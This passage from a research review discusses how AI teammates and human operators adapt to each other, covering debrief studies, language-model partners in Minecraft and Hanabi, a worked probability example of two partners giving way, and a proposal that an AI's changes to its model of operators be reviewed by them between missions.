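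*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, an experiment with 18 people, found that unexpected actions by the robot and mistakes that got in the partner's way were among the events that set off sudden changes in how a team worked. Debriefs might review such events. In *Becoming Team Members*, which used a simulated rescue task, the robot learned similar strategies for most participants. If that is typical, a separate model of every operator may add less than designers expect.

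*Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) reports that briefings and debriefings were very effective at aligning people's ideas of the robots during an inspection project. This is the project team's own judgement, not an experimental result, and it concerns what the people learned.

*Integrating Episodic and Semantic Memory in Machine Teammates* (Davis and Schleisman, 2024) comes closest to giving the AI its own part in the debrief. The system stores two-minute stretches of helicopter flight, groups them by measures such as how far the pilot strayed from the right heading, and records what happened after each kind of training. If earlier flights moved from a jerky group to a smoother one after extra practice in crowded airspace, the system can propose that practice again and predict the result. Its predictions were accurate on average, but in a simulation where the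 researchers had invented the effects of training. Nobody has shown that the system can learn from a real debrief, and its measures describe flying skill, so it wouldn't learn what a partner had been trying to do.

### Language models as partners

People can communicate much more easily with an AI partner that uses a language model, because they can tell it what they want. Gu and colleagues' Minecraft testbed includes such a partner, which turns plain instructions into actions and writes new code when it can't already carry one out. After a game, a player could tell it to leave the wood to them. But the model will start the next game without that instruction unless the software saves it and supplies it again.

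Much recent research tests something narrower than partnership with people. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) benchmarks how well language-model agents infer the reasons for moves in Hanabi. *Position* (2024) argues that many tests of this kind measure only whether a model can predict someone's behaviour, without requiring it to interact with them. A model might correctly predict that its partner will make tomato soup and still add an onion. Like human operators, an AI can therefore predict its partner's behaviour correctly and still perform poorly.

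In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against agents whose plans came from a language model. Nine chose these agents as the most human-like of three types, and one explained that agents felt more human when they seemed to adapt. These agents were opponents, but a teammate that seemed human could encourage people to make the familiar mistake of predicting a machine's choices by asking what a person would do.

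Few studies have examined long partnerships, such as a squadron would have when flying with the same software for weeks. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, but only two games with each.

### Is an AI that keeps adapting harder to predict?

An obvious objection to teaching the AI about its operators is that they would then have to learn a moving target. The ring-shaped kitchen shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a person and an agent are walking in opposite directions and meet. If exactly one of them turns round, they can both carry on. If neither does, or both do, they are still in each other's way. When the person turns round with probability *p* and the agent with probability *q*, independently of each other, the chance of clearing the path is

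*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If a person gives way 90% of the time and the agent never does, the path clears 90% of the time. If the agent also gives way 90% of the time, the path clears only 18% of the time, because both usually give way at once.

An agent can still adapt and be predictable if people know when and how it adapts. If it *always* turned and the person knew this, the person could keep walking and they would never get stuck. The trouble comes from not knowing whether the partner will change. The Overcooked agent trained on human play roughly followed such a rule. It held its course when carrying a plate and was flexible when carrying onions, which a player could learn in a few minutes.

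Keeping the AI fixed has a drawback, because people adapt to it anyway. Carroll and colleagues' agent learned from a model that assumed people never change, so it could not take advantage of players adapting to it. The self-play agents were rigid enough for people to predict, but their partners had to make all the adjustments and still scored lower.

Paleja and colleagues' experiment with editable trees gives the objection some support. Teams improved when the AI revised its own tree between rounds, but people rated working with it as less fluent than working with a tree they had edited themselves (p < .01). But they gave similarly low ratings to the hidden tree, which never changed, so the revisions can't fully explain the low ratings. The researchers also didn't ask people to predict their partner's moves, so we don't know whether the revisions made the AI harder to anticipate.

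Siu and colleagues (2021) draw on a distinction from robotics between predictable robots, which do what people expect, and legible robots, whose movements make their intentions clear. A legible partner can do something new without causing confusion. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes one way to make an agent's intentions clear in Overcooked, using on-screen arrows to show where it will probably go next. When the task is fast, though, people would have to divide their attention between it and the arrows, as they did with the decision tree in Minecraft.

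A simpler compromise is for the AI to make lasting changes only between missions, as part of the debrief. During a mission, it would adapt only in ways that its operators had already practised with. In the debrief, it would propose any changes to its stored model of them in plain words, such as "this pilot prefers to attack from the north", and they could correct or reject each one. The next brief would list what had changed. Researchers could compare this arrangement with an AI that adapts continuously and one that never adapts, asking operators in all three groups to predict their AI's next move before and after each mission.
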